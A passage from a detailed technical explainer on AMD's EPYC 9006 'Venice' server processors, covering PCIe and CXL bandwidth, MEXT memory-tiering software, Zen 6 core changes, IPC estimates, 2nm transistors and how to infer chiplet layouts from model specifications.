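| One Venice, SP7 | 96 (PCIe 6) | 768 GB/s | 1.5 times |
| Two Turin | 160 (PCIe 5) | 640 GB/s | |
| Two Venice, SP7 | 128 (PCIe 6) | 1,024 GB/s | 1.6 times |
| Two Venice, SP7, fewer lanes between processors | 160 (PCIe 6) | 1,280 GB/s | 2 times |

A device gains from the higher rate only if it also supports PCIe 6. A PCIe 5 card still runs at its old speed in a Venice server, so a customer who keeps existing cards gets fewer lanes than in a Turin server and no extra bandwidth per lane.

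Venice also has two features that spare the cores some data-handling work. Smart Data Cache Injection puts incoming network data directly into a processor cache, so the cores don't have to fetch it from main memory. SDXI copies data from one part of memory to another without occupying a core.

### Adding memory through CXL

Compute Express Link (CXL) is a protocol that runs over the same physical lanes as PCIe. A PCIe storage drive delivers data in blocks, which software must copy into main memory before a core can use them. With CXL, a core can read or write individual pieces of data on a memory card as if the card were part of main memory. The hardware also ensures that no core works with an outdated copy.

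A server maker can use CXL to add memory when all 16 channels are full. A card with 16 lanes can deliver up to 128 GB/s in each direction, more than the 102 GB/s of one MRDIMM channel. But its data takes longer to arrive because every request passes through the PCIe circuits and a controller on the card. The card also uses a sixth of the processor's lanes, leaving fewer for accelerators and network cards.

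Turin supports CXL 2.0, and Venice moves to CXL 3.1. GIGABYTE lists the improvements as twice the data rate, memory sharing between several servers, and direct traffic between devices. Under CXL 2.0, several servers can draw on one pool of memory, but each part of the pool belongs to one server at a time. Version 3 lets several servers work on the same data without each needing a copy. Besides the processor, this sharing requires suitable memory devices, switches and software.

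### MEXT: flash storage in place of DRAM

CXL lets a server use more memory, but the customer still has to buy it, and demand from AI data centres has made DRAM, the type of chip on ordinary memory modules, much more expensive. In June 2026, AMD bought MEXT, a Silicon Valley startup. *AMD takes over MEXT to 'address growing memory constraints'* (Shilov, 2026) describes MEXT's product as a way to make flash storage appear as DRAM to applications.

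An operating system divides memory into units called pages, often of 4 KB. Programs use some pages constantly and leave others untouched for long periods. MEXT's software moves these "cold" pages to flash drives, which cost far less per gigabyte than DRAM. Operating systems have done something similar for decades, but they normally bring a page back only when a program tries to use it, so the program has to wait. MEXT uses an AI model to predict which pages a program will soon need and returns them to DRAM in advance.

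The guesses have to be very good. Suppose that reading from DRAM takes 100 nanoseconds and reading from flash takes 100 microseconds, a thousand times as long. For a program that does nothing but wait for memory, one unexpected trip to flash in every 20,000 accesses raises the average to

100 + 100,000 ÷ 20,000 = 105 nanoseconds

and so slows the program by 5 percent. Most programs also spend time calculating and can tolerate more misses. A program with many cold pages and regular habits suits the method well, while one that jumps unpredictably through all its data does not.

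AMD presented MEXT together with the details of Venice at a November 2026 event in Las Vegas, which *AMD EPYC 9006 Venice Unveiled* (Chiappetta, 2026) calls AMD In Depth. AMD said that servers with half the usual DRAM had kept 95 percent of their performance. *AMD is running over 100 servers at 50% DRAM capacity with MEXT* (Roach, 2026) reports that this claim applies to certain applications. The claim comes from AMD's own IT department, which runs more than 100 servers this way and plans to have 2,000 in 2027.

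More than 100 working servers are better evidence than a laboratory demonstration, but AMD chose the applications and sells the product. Martin (2026), in *AMD Wants To Help Partners Cut High Memory Costs With Paid Software*, notes that MEXT is proprietary, paid software, so part of the saving on memory goes to AMD.

MEXT is also separate from the EPYC 9996, and the software is older than the chip. Alexey Stolyar, the technology chief of the server builder International Computer Concepts, told Martin that his company had sold it well before AMD bought the startup behind it. AMD includes MEXT in its architecture paper for the series, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 EPYC 'Venice' deep dive and benchmarking* calls the support on Venice preliminary.

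A customer can halve the DRAM in a Venice server without losing peak bandwidth by using 16 modules of half the capacity. In a server with one module per channel, removing eight of the 16 modules instead would leave eight channels empty and cut peak bandwidth from 1,638 to 819 GB/s.

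## The Zen 6 core and the 2nm process

AMD disclosed little of the Zen 6 core's design at the July launch. It described the core that November at the AMD In Depth event, in a talk by Mike Clark, an engineer who has worked on all six Zen generations. *Rzut okiem na najnowszą mikroarchitekturę AMD Zen 6/6C* (Wedelek, 2026) lists the core's dimensions stage by stage. It also lists Venice's I/O dies as 3nm, while AMD's slides list them as 6nm, so some of the article's other numbers may be wrong too. Most of the Zen 5 values used here for comparison are those AMD published when it introduced that core in 2024.

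### An instruction's path through the core

In a short loop that adds up a list of numbers, one instruction reads the next number from memory and adds it to a total. Another, called a branch, sends the program back to the start of the loop unless the list has ended.

Waiting for the outcome of every branch would slow a core down, so a branch predictor guesses the outcome from past behaviour. When a guess is wrong, the core has to discard the work it did after that branch. Suppose one instruction in five is a branch, the predictor gets 1 percent of branches wrong and each mistake wastes 15 cycles. A run of 1,000 instructions then has two mistakes and loses 30 cycles. A core that otherwise finishes four instructions per cycle would need 250 cycles for the run, so the mistakes make it take 12 percent longer.

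AMD reworked the branch predictor's tables and shortened the delay after a wrong guess. It also enlarged the return address stack from 52 entries to 64. This stack records where the program should continue after a subroutine. Zen 5 could already predict two taken branches (branches that jump elsewhere) per cycle, though Wedelek counts this among Zen 6's improvements.

The core then fetches up to 64 bytes of program code per cycle, the same as Zen 5. x86 instructions vary from 1 to 15 bytes in length, so the decoders have to find where each one starts before translating it into simpler internal operations. An op cache stores these translations, so our loop can skip the decoders after the first pass. AMD enlarged the op cache from 6K to 6.75K entries.

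Zen 5 has two groups of four decoders, but a thread running alone on a core can use only one group. A reader commenting on Wedelek's article says that a single thread on Zen 6 can use both. If so, the core can decode up to eight instructions per cycle for that thread, instead of four, when the program is too large for the op cache. AMD has not confirmed this.

Next, the core renames registers, the small storage locations that instructions work on. Programs reuse a few register names for unrelated values, and renaming gives each value its own physical register so that operations don't wait for each other unnecessarily. Zen 6 has 352 physical integer registers, up from 240. Like Zen 5, it can rename and dispatch eight operations per cycle. An earlier AMD document for developers, covered by Tom's Hardware, lists counters for unused dispatch slots. Programmers can use them to see whether a slot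 stayed empty because of a stall or because the core was serving the other thread.

Every dispatched operation also gets a place in the reorder buffer, which keeps it until all earlier operations have finished. This buffer grew from 448 entries to 640. The larger buffer helps most when the core needs data that isn't in any cache. A 100-nanosecond read from main memory takes 400 cycles at 4 GHz. The core can work on later operations while it waits, but only until the buffer is full. At two operations per cycle, 448 entries fill in 224 cycles and 640 entries fill in 320. In the extra time, the core can start more memory reads, so that several waits overlap.

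Dispatched operations wait in schedulers until their inputs are ready. Zen 5 has 88 scheduler entries for integer arithmetic and 56 for calculating memory addresses. Zen 6 has 96 entries that accept either kind and 48 for arithmetic only. (Wedelek calls these "units", but the core has only six arithmetic units, so they must be scheduler entries.) Both designs have 144 entries in total, but in Zen 6 arithmetic can use all 144 and address calculations can use up to 96.

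Zen 6 also divides its integer scheduler into smaller parts. HotHardware's *AMD Reveals New Zen 6 Details In First Official Document* had found signs of this in AMD's developer documentation and pointed out the risk. The core must choose a scheduler for each operation at dispatch, and a poor choice may leave the operation waiting in a busy queue while a unit served by another queue is idle.

The core has six arithmetic units, two of which can also multiply and three of which can resolve branches. It can make up to four memory reads and two writes per cycle. The write queue grew from 104 entries to 128, and the read queue now has 80.

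| Part of the core | Zen 5 | Zen 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Return address stack | 52 entries | 64 entries |
| Op cache | 6K entries | 6.75K entries |
| Operations dispatched per cycle | 8 | 8 |
| Scheduler entries open to integer arithmetic | 88 | 144 |
| Physical integer registers | 240 | 352 |
| Reorder buffer | 448 entries | 640 entries |
| Integer arithmetic units | 6 | 6 |
| Write queue | 104 entries | 128 entries |
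| First-level data cache | 48 KB | 48 KB |
| Second-level cache | 1 MB | 1 MB |

AMD kept the dispatch width and the number of integer units the same but enlarged the buffers and queues around them. The peak integer rate per cycle is therefore about the same as before, but Zen 6 should get closer to it in real programs.

Before November, Notebookcheck found 64 MB of third-level cache per die in a software patch, and Tom's Hardware's *Leaked 256-core Zen 6c EPYC CPU destroys Zen 5* mentioned reports that each 32-core chiplet has two separate 64 MB domains. At the November event, AMD instead presented a single 128 MB cache shared by up to 32 cores.

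### New vector instructions

A vector instruction performs the same calculation on many numbers at once. Zen 6 keeps Zen 5's 512-bit vectors, which hold sixteen 32-bit numbers. The new FP16 instructions calculate directly with 16-bit numbers, so each instruction handles 32 numbers. Zen 5 already supported BF16, another 16-bit format, which covers a wider range of values than FP16 but with less precision. Both formats are common in AI software.

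Many AI models run with even smaller numbers, 8-bit integers, to save memory and time. The VNNI instructions multiply pairs of these, add the products in groups of four and put the sums into a 32-bit total. AMD doubled the number of pipes that can execute them from two to four. A 512-bit vector holds 64 such integers, so if every pipe works at full width a core can do

2 × 64 = 128 multiplications per cycle in Zen 5

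4 × 64 = 256 multiplications per cycle in Zen 6

The core can load only 128 bytes per cycle, or two full vectors, so it must use each loaded number several times to keep four pipes busy. Matrix multiplication, the main operation in AI models, already reuses numbers this way, but a program that uses each number once will gain little.

Overclock3D's *AMD officially confirms fresh next-gen Zen 6 CPU details* lists more instructions from AMD's update to the GCC compiler. AVX_IFMA multiplies large integers, which is useful in encryption, and AVX_NE_CONVERT converts 16-bit numbers to 32-bit ones. AVX512_BMM multiplies matrices whose entries are single bits. Existing programs run on Zen 6 without these instructions, but they benefit from them only after someone recompiles the programs or updates their libraries.

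AMD's architecture paper also mentions future support for ACE, a set of AI instructions for x86 processors. According to XPU.pub, these will arrive with Zen 7 in 2028, so Venice doesn't have them.

### What Zen 6c gives up

AMD's technology chief, Mark Papermaster, promised that the company's first compact core, Zen 4c, would have the same functions as Zen 4 in about half the area, according to a keynote that SemiAnalysis quotes. Zen 6c follows the same approach, with the same pipeline, vector instructions and 1 MB of L2 cache as Zen 6.

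Unlike Zen 5c, which had only 2 MB of L3 per core, Zen 6c has 4 MB, as much as the full version.

| | Zen 6 | Zen 6c |
|---|---|---|
| Cores per chiplet | 12 | 32 |
| L3 per chiplet | 48 MB | 128 MB |
| L3 per core | 4 MB | 4 MB |
| Most cores in one processor | 96 | 256 |
| Most L3 without stacked cache | 384 MB | 1,024 MB |
| Highest clock in the SP7 range | 5.0 GHz | 4.1 GHz |

The main sacrifice is clock speed. XPU.pub describes the EPYC 9686F as a 500-watt model with 96 full cores, a base clock of 3.4 GHz and a boost clock of 5 GHz. It has 5.2 watts per core, more than twice the 2.3 watts of the 256-core EPYC 9996, and its base clock is a third higher. The fastest Turin models also reached 5 GHz, but with at most 64 cores.

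TecStudio's *AMD detalha Zen 6 para servidores com ganho de IPC* (2026) also lists lower latency as an aim of the full version. A smaller L3 cache shared by 12 cores can have lower latency than a larger one shared by 32, even when both have the same capacity per core.

AMD's choice of chiplet also explains why the maximum number of full cores fell from 128 to 96. Turin reached 128 with 16 eight-core chiplets, while the 96-core Venice has eight 12-core chiplets. Wccftech's *AMD Zen 6 CPU Core ISA Revealed* had reported that AMD's coming desktop processors, which will have up to 24 cores, would also have 12 cores per cluster.

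Customers can still buy more L3 per core. According to XPU.pub, the EPYC 9176F appears to have four 12-core chiplets with four cores active on each, so it has 192 MB of L3 for 16 cores, or 12 MB per core.

### How much more work per clock cycle

Testers compare the instructions per clock (IPC) of two cores by running the same program on both at the same clock speed and timing each run. If the old core takes 100 seconds and the new one takes 80, the new core's IPC is 25 percent higher.

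| Estimate | Month in 2026 | Chips compared | IPC gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPU.pub | July | Venice and Turin | about 20% |
| Leaked test, reported by Tom's Hardware | October | EPYC 9996 and a desktop Zen 5 chip | about 24% |
| AMD, business and cloud programs | November | 16 Zen 6c cores and 16 Zen 5 cores | 20% |
| AMD, AI programs | November | the same | 31% |
| AMD, average | November | the same | 27% |

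XPU.pub worked from AMD's performance figures from the launch, before it knew the core's design. It attributed perhaps half of the 20 percent to the core and the rest to the larger L3 and faster memory.

The October figure came from comparing a Geekbench 7 result for an EPYC 9996, posted online, with an enthusiast's run of the same test on a Ryzen 7 9700X, an eight-core desktop processor, at the same clock. Another estimate that week was only 15 percent. Tom's Hardware warned of many confounding factors in the comparison. A single busy core on the EPYC can use far more L3 than one on the Ryzen, which inflates the gain, while server memory usually takes longer to respond than desktop memory, which reduces it.

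AMD's own test also has an unusual set-up. Rißka reports in *AMD Zen 6* that AMD compared 16 active Zen 6c cores on one chiplet with 16 Zen 5 cores spread over two. Rißka remarks that companies usually depart from the standard single-core comparison only when this gives them a larger number, but concedes that the different chiplet sizes make a fair multi-core test difficult.

The cache sizes show how the set-up could favour Zen 6c. The Zen 5 cores had two 32 MB caches between them, or 4 MB per core. If AMD left the whole L3 of the new chiplet switched on, each of the 16 active Zen 6c cores had

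128 MB ÷ 16 = 8 MB

When all the cores on an EPYC 9996 are busy, each has 4 MB of cache. The Zen 5 cores also had to exchange data between two chiplets, while the Zen 6c cores shared one. But the 192-core Turin has compact cores with only 2 MB each, so a customer who replaces that model gets a bigger increase in cache per core than the full-load numbers in this test suggest.

The average of 27 percent depends heavily on AI programs. An even split between 20 and 31 would give 25.5 percent. To reach 27, AI programs need a weight of

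(27 − 20) ÷ (31 − 20) = 0.64

or about two thirds. They are also the programs most likely to use the two added VNNI pipes. For a database or web server, 20 percent is the better guide, and it matches XPU.pub's July estimate.

The EPYC 9996 also has a higher base clock than the 192-core Turin, at 2.55 GHz compared with 2.25 GHz. If its IPC is 20 percent higher, each core would do roughly 1.20 × 2.55 ÷ 2.25 = 1.36 times as much work per second at base clock.

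### UPP, UBPS and FAST

How fast the cores run in practice depends on the power available to them. AMD's architecture paper names its new power controls UPP, UBPS and FAST. According to Itdaily's *AMD Epyc Venice*, UPP stands for Unified Power Provisioning and gives the processor and its memory modules a shared power budget. For example, a server might set aside 600 watts for the processor and 200 for memory, but the modules may need only 120 watts while a program calculates a lot and reads little. UPP lets the processor use the other 80 watts, which would go unused if the budgets were separate.

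StorageReview describes two other controls, one that keeps selected cores at a high clock and one that limits power at light loads. The first is probably FAST, which would make the second UBPS.

Both take advantage of how steeply power rises with clock speed. A higher clock speed usually needs a higher voltage, and switching power is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage. If voltage rises in proportion to clock speed, power grows with the cube of the clock speed. Limiting a core that could reach 4.1 GHz to 3.5 GHz would then reduce its speed by 15 percent and its power by 38 percent.

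The same rule shows why slowing background work slightly can help urgent work a lot. Take a chip with 256 cores, 32 of which run something urgent. If the other 224 slow down by 5 percent, each saves

1 − 0.95³ = 14 percent

of its power. Together they free as much power as 32 cores normally use. The urgent cores can therefore double their power, which raises their clock by 26 percent. Real chips gain less, because part of their power goes to leakage and to the I/O dies, which don't follow the rule.

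### Nanosheet transistors

TSMC changed the shape of the transistor for its 2nm process, N2, mainly to reduce leakage, the current that gets through when a transistor should be off. In a transistor, current flows through a channel between two contacts, the source and the drain, and the voltage on a gate beside the channel switches the current on or off. When the channel is very short, the drain's electric field also affects the current, so the gate can't shut it off completely.

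TSMC's 3nm process uses FinFETs, transistors whose channel is a thin upright fin with the gate on three sides. The gate has the weakest control at the bottom of the fin, which joins the silicon underneath. In a nanosheet transistor, the channel is a stack of flat sheets, and the gate surrounds each sheet completely. No part of the channel is far from the gate, so the drain has less influence over the channel.

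A standard formula shows how much this can matter:

leakage ∝ 10^(−V ÷ S)

V is the threshold voltage, at which the transistor turns on, and S is the change in gate voltage that cuts the current to a tenth. S can't fall below about 60 millivolts in an ordinary transistor at room temperature, and better gate control brings it closer to that limit. In an illustrative case with a threshold of 300 millivolts, lowering S from 70 to 65 millivolts cuts leakage by more than half.

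A chip designer can also keep leakage at its old level and lower the threshold voltage, in this example to 279 millivolts, so that the transistor works at a lower supply voltage. Switching power depends on the square of the supply voltage, so a 5 percent lower voltage cuts that power by about 10 percent.

Nanosheets also let designers size transistors more finely. Designers increase a FinFET's current by adding whole fins, but they can adjust a nanosheet's width in smaller steps.

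TSMC says its 2nm process uses 24 to 35 percent less power than its 3nm process at the same speed, or delivers 15 percent more performance at the same power. A customer can also take some of each, as AMD seems to have done. The EPYC 9996 has a 13 percent higher base clock and 10 percent less rated power per core than the 192-core Turin, whose compute chiplets are on 3nm. AMD also changed the core and the packaging, so the process accounts for only part of the difference.

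AMD's 2025 announcement identified the process as N2, and AMD's *Agentic AI* (2026) says only "2 nm". TweakTown's *AMD's next-gen Zen 6 EPYC Venice CPU* and Wedelek specify N2P, TSMC's improved version of N2. TSMC's figures for N2 are therefore only a rough guide to what AMD gained.

### First at what?

Samsung announced the Exynos 2600, a phone processor made on its own 2nm process, in December 2025. In a January headline, Wccftech still called AMD's chips the world's first on 2nm.

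AMD's own claim in April 2025 was narrower, covering only high-performance computing products on TSMC's N2. Chipmakers use "high-performance computing" as a category that includes server processors, PC processors and AI accelerators, but not phone chips. The claim was also about working samples, so it doesn't establish who sold a 2nm chip first.

Two headlines from July 2026 qualify the "first" claim differently. Mujtaba (2026), in *AMD's Zen 6 EPYC Venice Pictured as a 256-Core Monster*, calls Venice the first 2nm chip of this class to enter its volume ramp, which comes after sampling. Amir (2026), in *AMD's Venice is the first 2nm x86 server chip*, mentions no production milestone and limits the claim to x86 server chips.

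Amir's version depends on whether Intel's 18A process counts as 2nm-class. The name stands for 18 ångströms, or 1.8 nanometres. Intel offers 18A as a rival to TSMC's N2, and both processes use gates that surround the channel. Intel makes the compute dies of its Xeon 6+ server processors on 18A, and XPU.pub wrote in its article on the Venice launch that Intel had recently launched those processors. If 18A belongs to the 2nm class, Venice was not the first x86 server chip of that class to launch, and the claim holds only for processes that their makers call 2nm.

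Unlike N2, Intel's 18A process delivers power through wires on the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signal wires on the front. Even so, according to XPU.pub, the small cores in Xeon 6+ have lower IPC and clock speeds than Zen 6c.

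## The 192-core version with 768 MB of cache

On paper, AMD could build a 192-core Venice from either of its two compute chiplets. With the 12-core chiplet, which holds full Zen 6 cores and 48 MB of L3 cache, it would need 16:

16 × 12 = 192 cores

16 × 48 MB = 768 MB of L3 cache

With the 32-core chiplet, which holds compact Zen 6c cores and 128 MB, it would need six:

6 × 32 = 192 cores

6 × 128 MB = 768 MB of L3 cache

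On January 5, Wccftech reported that Venice would come in a standard version with 192 cores and 768 MB of L3 cache across 16 chiplets. The EPYC 9966, which AMD launched in July, has the same core count and cache but almost certainly uses six chiplets. Both types of chiplet have 4 MB of L3 per core, so the matching cache total doesn't support the January report. The difference matters to customers because the 9966 reaches only 4 GHz, while full cores reach 5 GHz in other Venice models.

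### Where the 16 chiplets came from

Wccftech gave no source for the 192-core version. It repeated the sentence word for word in a later article on the size of Venice's dies. Neither Su's presentation nor AMD's press release mentioned this version.

An earlier Wccftech article on AMD's leaked platform slides instead listed Venice with 96 full cores, up to eight chiplets and 384 MB of L3, which matches what AMD later launched. It also listed Turin with up to 16 chiplets.

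In May 2025, Tom's Hardware's *AMD 6th Gen EPYC 9006 Venice CPUs* covered an earlier leak that gave a limit of 96 full cores for the smaller SP8 socket, but the limit for SP7 was still unknown. The report of 192 cores and 768 MB of cache most likely came from assuming that SP7 would keep Turin's 16 chiplets, with 12 cores on each, though nothing confirms this.

Wccftech may instead have heard about a real 192-core chip and reported the wrong type of core. AMD's partners tested such chips before the launch. Tom's Hardware's *AMD Zen 6 'Venice' ES chips break cover* describes six test results from engineering samples with up to 192 cores, 32 per chiplet. TweakTown, writing about the same samples, expected the full-core version to have at most 96 cores on eight chiplets.

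Silicon area would not have ruled out 16 chiplets. Wccftech's *AMD Zen 6 CCD Reportedly Measures 76mm2* (2026) gives 76 mm² for the 12-core chiplet and about 156 mm² for the 32-core one. Sixteen 12-core chiplets would total 1,216 mm², slightly less than the 1,248 mm² of the eight compute dies in the 256-core EPYC 9996.

Power is a more likely obstacle. The 96-core EPYC 9686F has 5.2 watts per core, while 192 cores in a 600-watt processor would have 3.1 watts each. At that power, full cores would have to run well below their top speed most of the time. Based on the reported die sizes, each full core and its share of the chiplet takes up 6.3 mm², compared with 4.9 mm² for a compact core. AMD would have paid for larger cores without being able to use much of their extra speed.

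AMD doesn't publish the number of chiplets in the 9966. The best evidence that it has six is the neighbouring EPYC 9846, which AMD lists with 168 cores and the same 768 MB of cache. To reach 168 cores, sixteen chiplets would need 10.5 active cores each, while six would need 28.

### Do full cores stop at 96 or 128?

Tom's Hardware wrote at the launch that Venice has up to 128 full Zen 6 cores, and that only the high-frequency models stop at 96. XPU.pub, StorageReview and TweakTown's *AMD announces 6th Gen AMD EPYC 'Venice' CPUs* all give 96 as the maximum number of full cores.

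AMD's product pages don't name the type of core, but their figures settle the question. The 128-core model on the SP7 socket is the EPYC 9756, for which AMD lists 512 MB of L3 and a maximum clock of 4 GHz. With 12-core chiplets, neither number comes out whole:

128 ÷ 12 = 10.7 chiplets

512 ÷ 48 = 10.7 chiplets

A 128-core model with 512 MB of cache fits exactly four 32-core chiplets. The largest SP8 model, the EPYC 9746, has the same core count and cache, so it must also use compact cores. The 9686F has 96 cores and 384 MB of cache, which fits eight 12-core chiplets, and AMD gives its maximum clock as 5 GHz. The limit for full cores is therefore 96.

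The 128-core EPYC 9756 has four chiplets of 32 compact cores, while its Turin predecessor, the 9755, has 16 chiplets of eight full cores. The change is easy to miss because both processors have 128 cores, 512 MB of L3 and a 500-watt rating. The base clock rose from 2.7 to 3.15 GHz, and the maximum fell from 4.1 to 4.0 GHz.

### How to decode a model

The model number gives some of the information. The initial 9 marks AMD's main server line, and the final digit is the generation, so a Venice model ends in 6 and a Turin model in 5, apart from any letter after it. The second digit rises with the number of cores. Models starting with 93 have 32 cores, those with 95 have 64, and those with 97 have 128. An F at the end marks a high-frequency model. None of this reveals the type of core, but three other specifications usually do:

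1. Divide the L3 cache by 48 MB and by 128 MB. A whole number is a possible count of 12-core or 32-core chiplets.
2. Divide the number of cores by each possible count. The result should be a whole number no higher than 12 or 32, since AMD normally leaves the same number of cores active on every chiplet.
3. If both types still fit, look at the maximum clock. Compact cores in Venice reach at most 4.1 GHz, and the full-core models all go higher.

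The EPYC 9176F has 16 cores and 192 MB of L3. That matches four full-core chiplets with 48 MB each, and it can't be a whole number of compact chiplets, which have 128 MB each. Each of the four chiplets therefore has four active cores and eight disabled ones. The 5 GHz maximum clock confirms that they are full cores. The chip suits software licensed per core, because the customer gets fast cores with plenty of cache and pays licence fees on only 16 of them.

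The EPYC 9656 has 96 cores and 512 MB of cache, a combination that fits only four 32-core chiplets with 24 cores active on each. Its maximum clock is 3.7 GHz, compared with 5 GHz for the 9686F, and its power rating is 400 watts instead of 500. A 96-core model can therefore have either full cores or the kind used in the 32-core chiplets.

The 9846's 768 MB of cache fits either 16 chiplets or six, but its 168 cores divide evenly only among six. That gives each chiplet 28 active cores, so AMD can use chiplets with up to four faulty cores.

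The table applies the method to the nine SP7 models that Itdaily lists.

| Model | Cores | L3 cache | Base / maximum clock | Power | Chiplets × active cores | Core type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPYC 9996 | 256 | 1,024 MB | 2.55 / 4.1 GHz | 600 W | 8 × 32 | Compact |
| EPYC 9966 | 192 | 768 MB | 2.9 / 4.0 GHz | 600 W | 6 × 32 | Compact |
| EPYC 9846 | 168 | 768 MB | 2.85 / 3.7 GHz | 500 W | 6 × 28 | Compact |
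| EPYC 9756 | 128 | 512 MB | 3.15 / 4.0 GHz | 500 W | 4 × 32 | Compact |
| EPYC 9656 | 96 | 512 MB | 3.05 / 3.7 GHz | 400 W | 4 × 24 | Compact |
| EPYC 9686F | 96 | 384 MB | 3.4 / 5.0 GHz | 500 W | 8 × 12 | Full |
| EPYC 9G76 | 96 | 384 MB | 3.4 / 4.8 GHz | 500 W | 8 × 12 | Full |
| EPYC 9586F | 64 | 384 MB | 3.75 / 5.0 GHz | 500 W | 8 × 8 | Full |
| EPYC 9556 | 64 | 384 MB | 2.75 / 4.3 GHz | 300 W | 8 × 8 | Full |

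The 9686F and 9G76 need the third step, because three compact chiplets would also give 96 cores and 384 MB of cache. Itdaily's list leaves out the 400-watt, 256-core EPYC 9956, which StorageReview found in AMD's footnotes.

The number of PCIe lanes also varies among SP7 processors. AMD lists 96 lanes for the 9996, 9966 and 9846, but 128 for the 9756 and 9686F. This probably explains why published figures for the socket disagree. A customer who needs to attach many devices to a single processor may do better with one of the smaller models.

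### Where the method fails

The method assumes that AMD leaves all the L3 cache on each chiplet enabled, which it doesn't always do in the cheaper models. AMD lists the EPYC 9116 with 16 cores and 48 MB of L3. A single 12-core chiplet can't supply 16 cores, and the 9116's maximum clock of 4.5 GHz is too high for compact cores, so it probably has two chiplets, each with eight active cores and half its L3 enabled.

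Tom's Hardware lists another exception, the EPYC 9736, with 128 cores and only 256 MB of cache. Four 32-core chiplets with 64 MB active on each would fit both numbers, while two with the full 128 MB each would supply only 64 cores. The four-chiplet layout would also match the 64 MB per die that Notebookcheck found in a software patch before AMD presented the 128 MB cache.

A mistake in a published table can also cause a mismatch. Tom's Hardware lists the 64-core EPYC 9526 at 3.25 and 4 GHz and 300 watts, the same figures as for the EPYC 9536P one row above. AMD lists the 9526 at 2.75 and 3.7 GHz and 220 watts.

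The same table lists a maximum clock of 3.7 GHz for the 96-core EPYC 9676F, although every other F model in it reaches 5 GHz. XPU.pub mentions a base clock of 3.1 GHz for what seems to be this chip, while the table has 2.8 GHz. AMD's product page is the safer source when the numbers are inconsistent.

### SP7 or SP8

AMD divides the EPYC 9006 series into four families. AMD's *The Agentic Era Runs on a CPU Foundation* (2026) describes their uses as running AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps), supplying accelerators with data, and handling general-purpose work such as databases.

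| Family | Most cores | Memory | Main customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9006 SP7 | 256 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Cloud companies, research centres, AI servers |
| 9006 SP8 | 128 | 8 channels of DDR5 | Businesses, telecom and storage |
| 9006X SP7 (Venice-X) | 96 | 16 channels of DDR5 | Simulation and chip design |
| 9006 LP (Verano) | 72 | 24 channels of LPDDR5X | AI servers |

The two 128-core models give the clearest comparison of the sockets. The 9756 on SP7 and the 9746 on SP8 have the same number of cores, the same cache and the same maximum clock. The SP8 model has a lower power rating, 400 watts instead of 500, and a lower base clock, 2.9 GHz instead of 3.15. It also has half the memory bandwidth. With MRDIMMs, the peaks per core are

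SP7: 1,638 GB/s ÷ 128 = 12.8 GB/s

SP8: 819 GB/s ÷ 128 = 6.4 GB/s

The SP8 figure is the same as for the 256-core 9996, which has twice the cores and channels. Programs that read heavily from memory, such as the weather model WRF, would gain most from SP7's extra bandwidth.

SP8 allows two memory modules on each of its eight channels, so a server can hold 16 modules per processor, as many as an SP7 server with one per channel. The second module on each channel adds capacity but doesn't raise peak bandwidth.

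SP8 also replaces AMD's separate EPYC 8000 series, which served telecom companies whose equipment has to meet strict rules on heat. The smallest SP8 model, the EPYC 9016, has eight cores. XPU.pub recommends it for storage servers, which move a lot of data through memory and PCIe but do little computation.

Tom's Hardware lists three 32-core processors in the SP8 range. The EPYC 9336 has a single compact chiplet with 128 MB of L3 and reaches 3.7 GHz at 195 watts. The EPYC 9356 has four full-core chiplets with eight active cores each and reaches 4.5 GHz at 250 watts. The 9376F has the same cores and cache as the 9356 but reaches 5 GHz at 285 watts. A customer who only needs to run many small jobs can save 90 watts per processor by choosing the 9336 over the 9376F.

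### Venice-X

Venice-X adds stacked cache to the 96-core version with full cores. Its total of 1,152 MB is three times the 9686F's 384 MB, as AMD points out. Each of the eight chiplets has

1,152 MB ÷ 8 = 144 MB

made up of its own 48 MB and another 96 MB on the cache die. The decoding method doesn't work here, because it leaves out the stacked cache.

Venice-X has only 12.5 percent more total cache than the 9996, which has no stacked cache, but it has 12 MB per core instead of 4 MB. A simulation with 960 MB of data divided among 96 cores needs 10 MB per core, which fits in the cache of Venice-X but not in that of the 9686F. Divided among 256 cores, the same simulation needs 3.75 MB per core and would just fit in the 9996. Venice-X is therefore most useful for programs that can't spread over that many cores, need fast cores or have expensive per-core licences. AMD names chip design, financial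 services and technical computing as its main uses.

AMD has already offered 96 cores and 1,152 MB of L3 in the EPYC 9684X of 2023, part of a series code-named Genoa-X. The main differences are clock speed and how AMD divides the cache. The older chip reaches 3.7 GHz, while AMD says Venice-X reaches about 5.15 GHz, 39 percent more.

*AMD EPYC Verano "Highest Frequency" & Venice-X "3D V-Cache" CPUs Launch* (Mujtaba, 2026) also reports 50 percent more addressable cache per core. This fits the cache a single core can reach, which rises from 96 MB on each of Genoa-X's 12 chiplets to 144 MB on each of Venice-X's eight. It can't refer to total cache divided by the number of cores, because that ratio hasn't changed.

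According to Mujtaba, AMD places the cache dies beneath the cores. In Genoa-X the cache dies sit on top, so some of the heat must pass through extra silicon to reach the cooler. Putting the cores nearer the cooler helps them run faster, although the newer core and manufacturing process also contribute to the higher clock speed. Microsoft plans to use Venice-X in its Azure HXv2 cloud machines, with 192 cores in each two-socket server.

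### Verano

Verano shares the 9006 series name and the Zen 6 core, but AMD doesn't count it as a Venice chip. It has up to 72 cores that reach 5 GHz and is mainly meant to host accelerators. XPU.pub expects it in Helios 500, the successor to the Helios rack that Su showed in January.

The biggest change is that Verano uses LPDDR5X, a low-power memory developed for phones and laptops. Manufacturers usually solder it to the circuit board in those devices, but in a data centre, one faulty chip could then mean replacing the whole board. Verano instead uses SOCAMM2, a small removable memory module that a technician can swap. Verano's 24 memory channels don't necessarily provide more bandwidth than the 16 in SP7, because LPDDR5X channels are usually narrower than server DDR5 channels.

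Verano also has a faster version of xGMI, AMD's own link between processors and accelerators. Each lane runs at 112 billion transfers per second, 1.75 times PCIe 6's 64 billion. This helps when a processor constantly exchanges data with AMD's accelerators, but a server with another company's accelerators would still have to use PCIe.

StorageReview reports that some customers will also use Verano for general-purpose work where they need the most performance per watt. For most other buyers, Verano is a poor substitute for Venice because it has only 72 cores and uses a less common kind of memory.

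AMD has not yet explained how it will build the chip. Six 12-core chiplets would give 72 cores, and a new I/O die could add the LPDDR5X controllers. XPU.pub points out that AMD could also put everything on a single die. The socket is also uncertain, since Mujtaba and Tom's Hardware place Verano on SP8 while XPU.pub describes a different package.

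## Venice in the Helios rack

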